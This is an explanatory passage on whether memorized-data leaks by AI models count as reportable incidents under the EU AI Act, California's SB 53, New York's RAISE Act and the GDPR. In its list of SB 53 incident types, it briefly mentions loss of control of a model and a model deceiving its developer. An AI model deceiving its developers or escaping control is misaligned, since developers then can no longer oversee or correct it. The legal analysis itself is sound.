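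The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A leaked key would count only if a break-in caused serious harm, and hazardous details would count only after somebody used them. Leaks of personal data are the most likely to count, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. A developer whose model unlawfully revealed many people's diagnoses would find it hard to argue that no such right was involved.

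Article 73 of the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time after a death or a widespread infringement. The Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so this duty may not apply yet. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. An ordinary chatbot built on a smaller model may fall under neither article.

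California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a critical safety incident means one of four things:

- death or injury from unauthorized access to a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- death or injury from loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

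A risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A leaked address can't meet that standard, and a leaked key could do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

Hazardous details could create a catastrophic risk if they amounted to expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but the developer would not have to report the leak until harm had occurred. The law also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form outside an AI model's output. Memorized text usually comes from a public page, so the exclusion would often apply while that page is online. It might stop applying if the page disappeared and only models still reproduced the text.

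Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. A finder who believes a model has contributed to such an incident doesn't have to rely on the developer to tell the state. The office may review the report, but the law doesn't require it to.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers less time than California does to report critical safety incidents. Its final version closely follows California's law, so most memorized leaks will probably fall outside it for the same reasons. For a leaked address in Europe, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline is the most likely to apply, but it applies only if a regulator regards the model's answer as a data breach.
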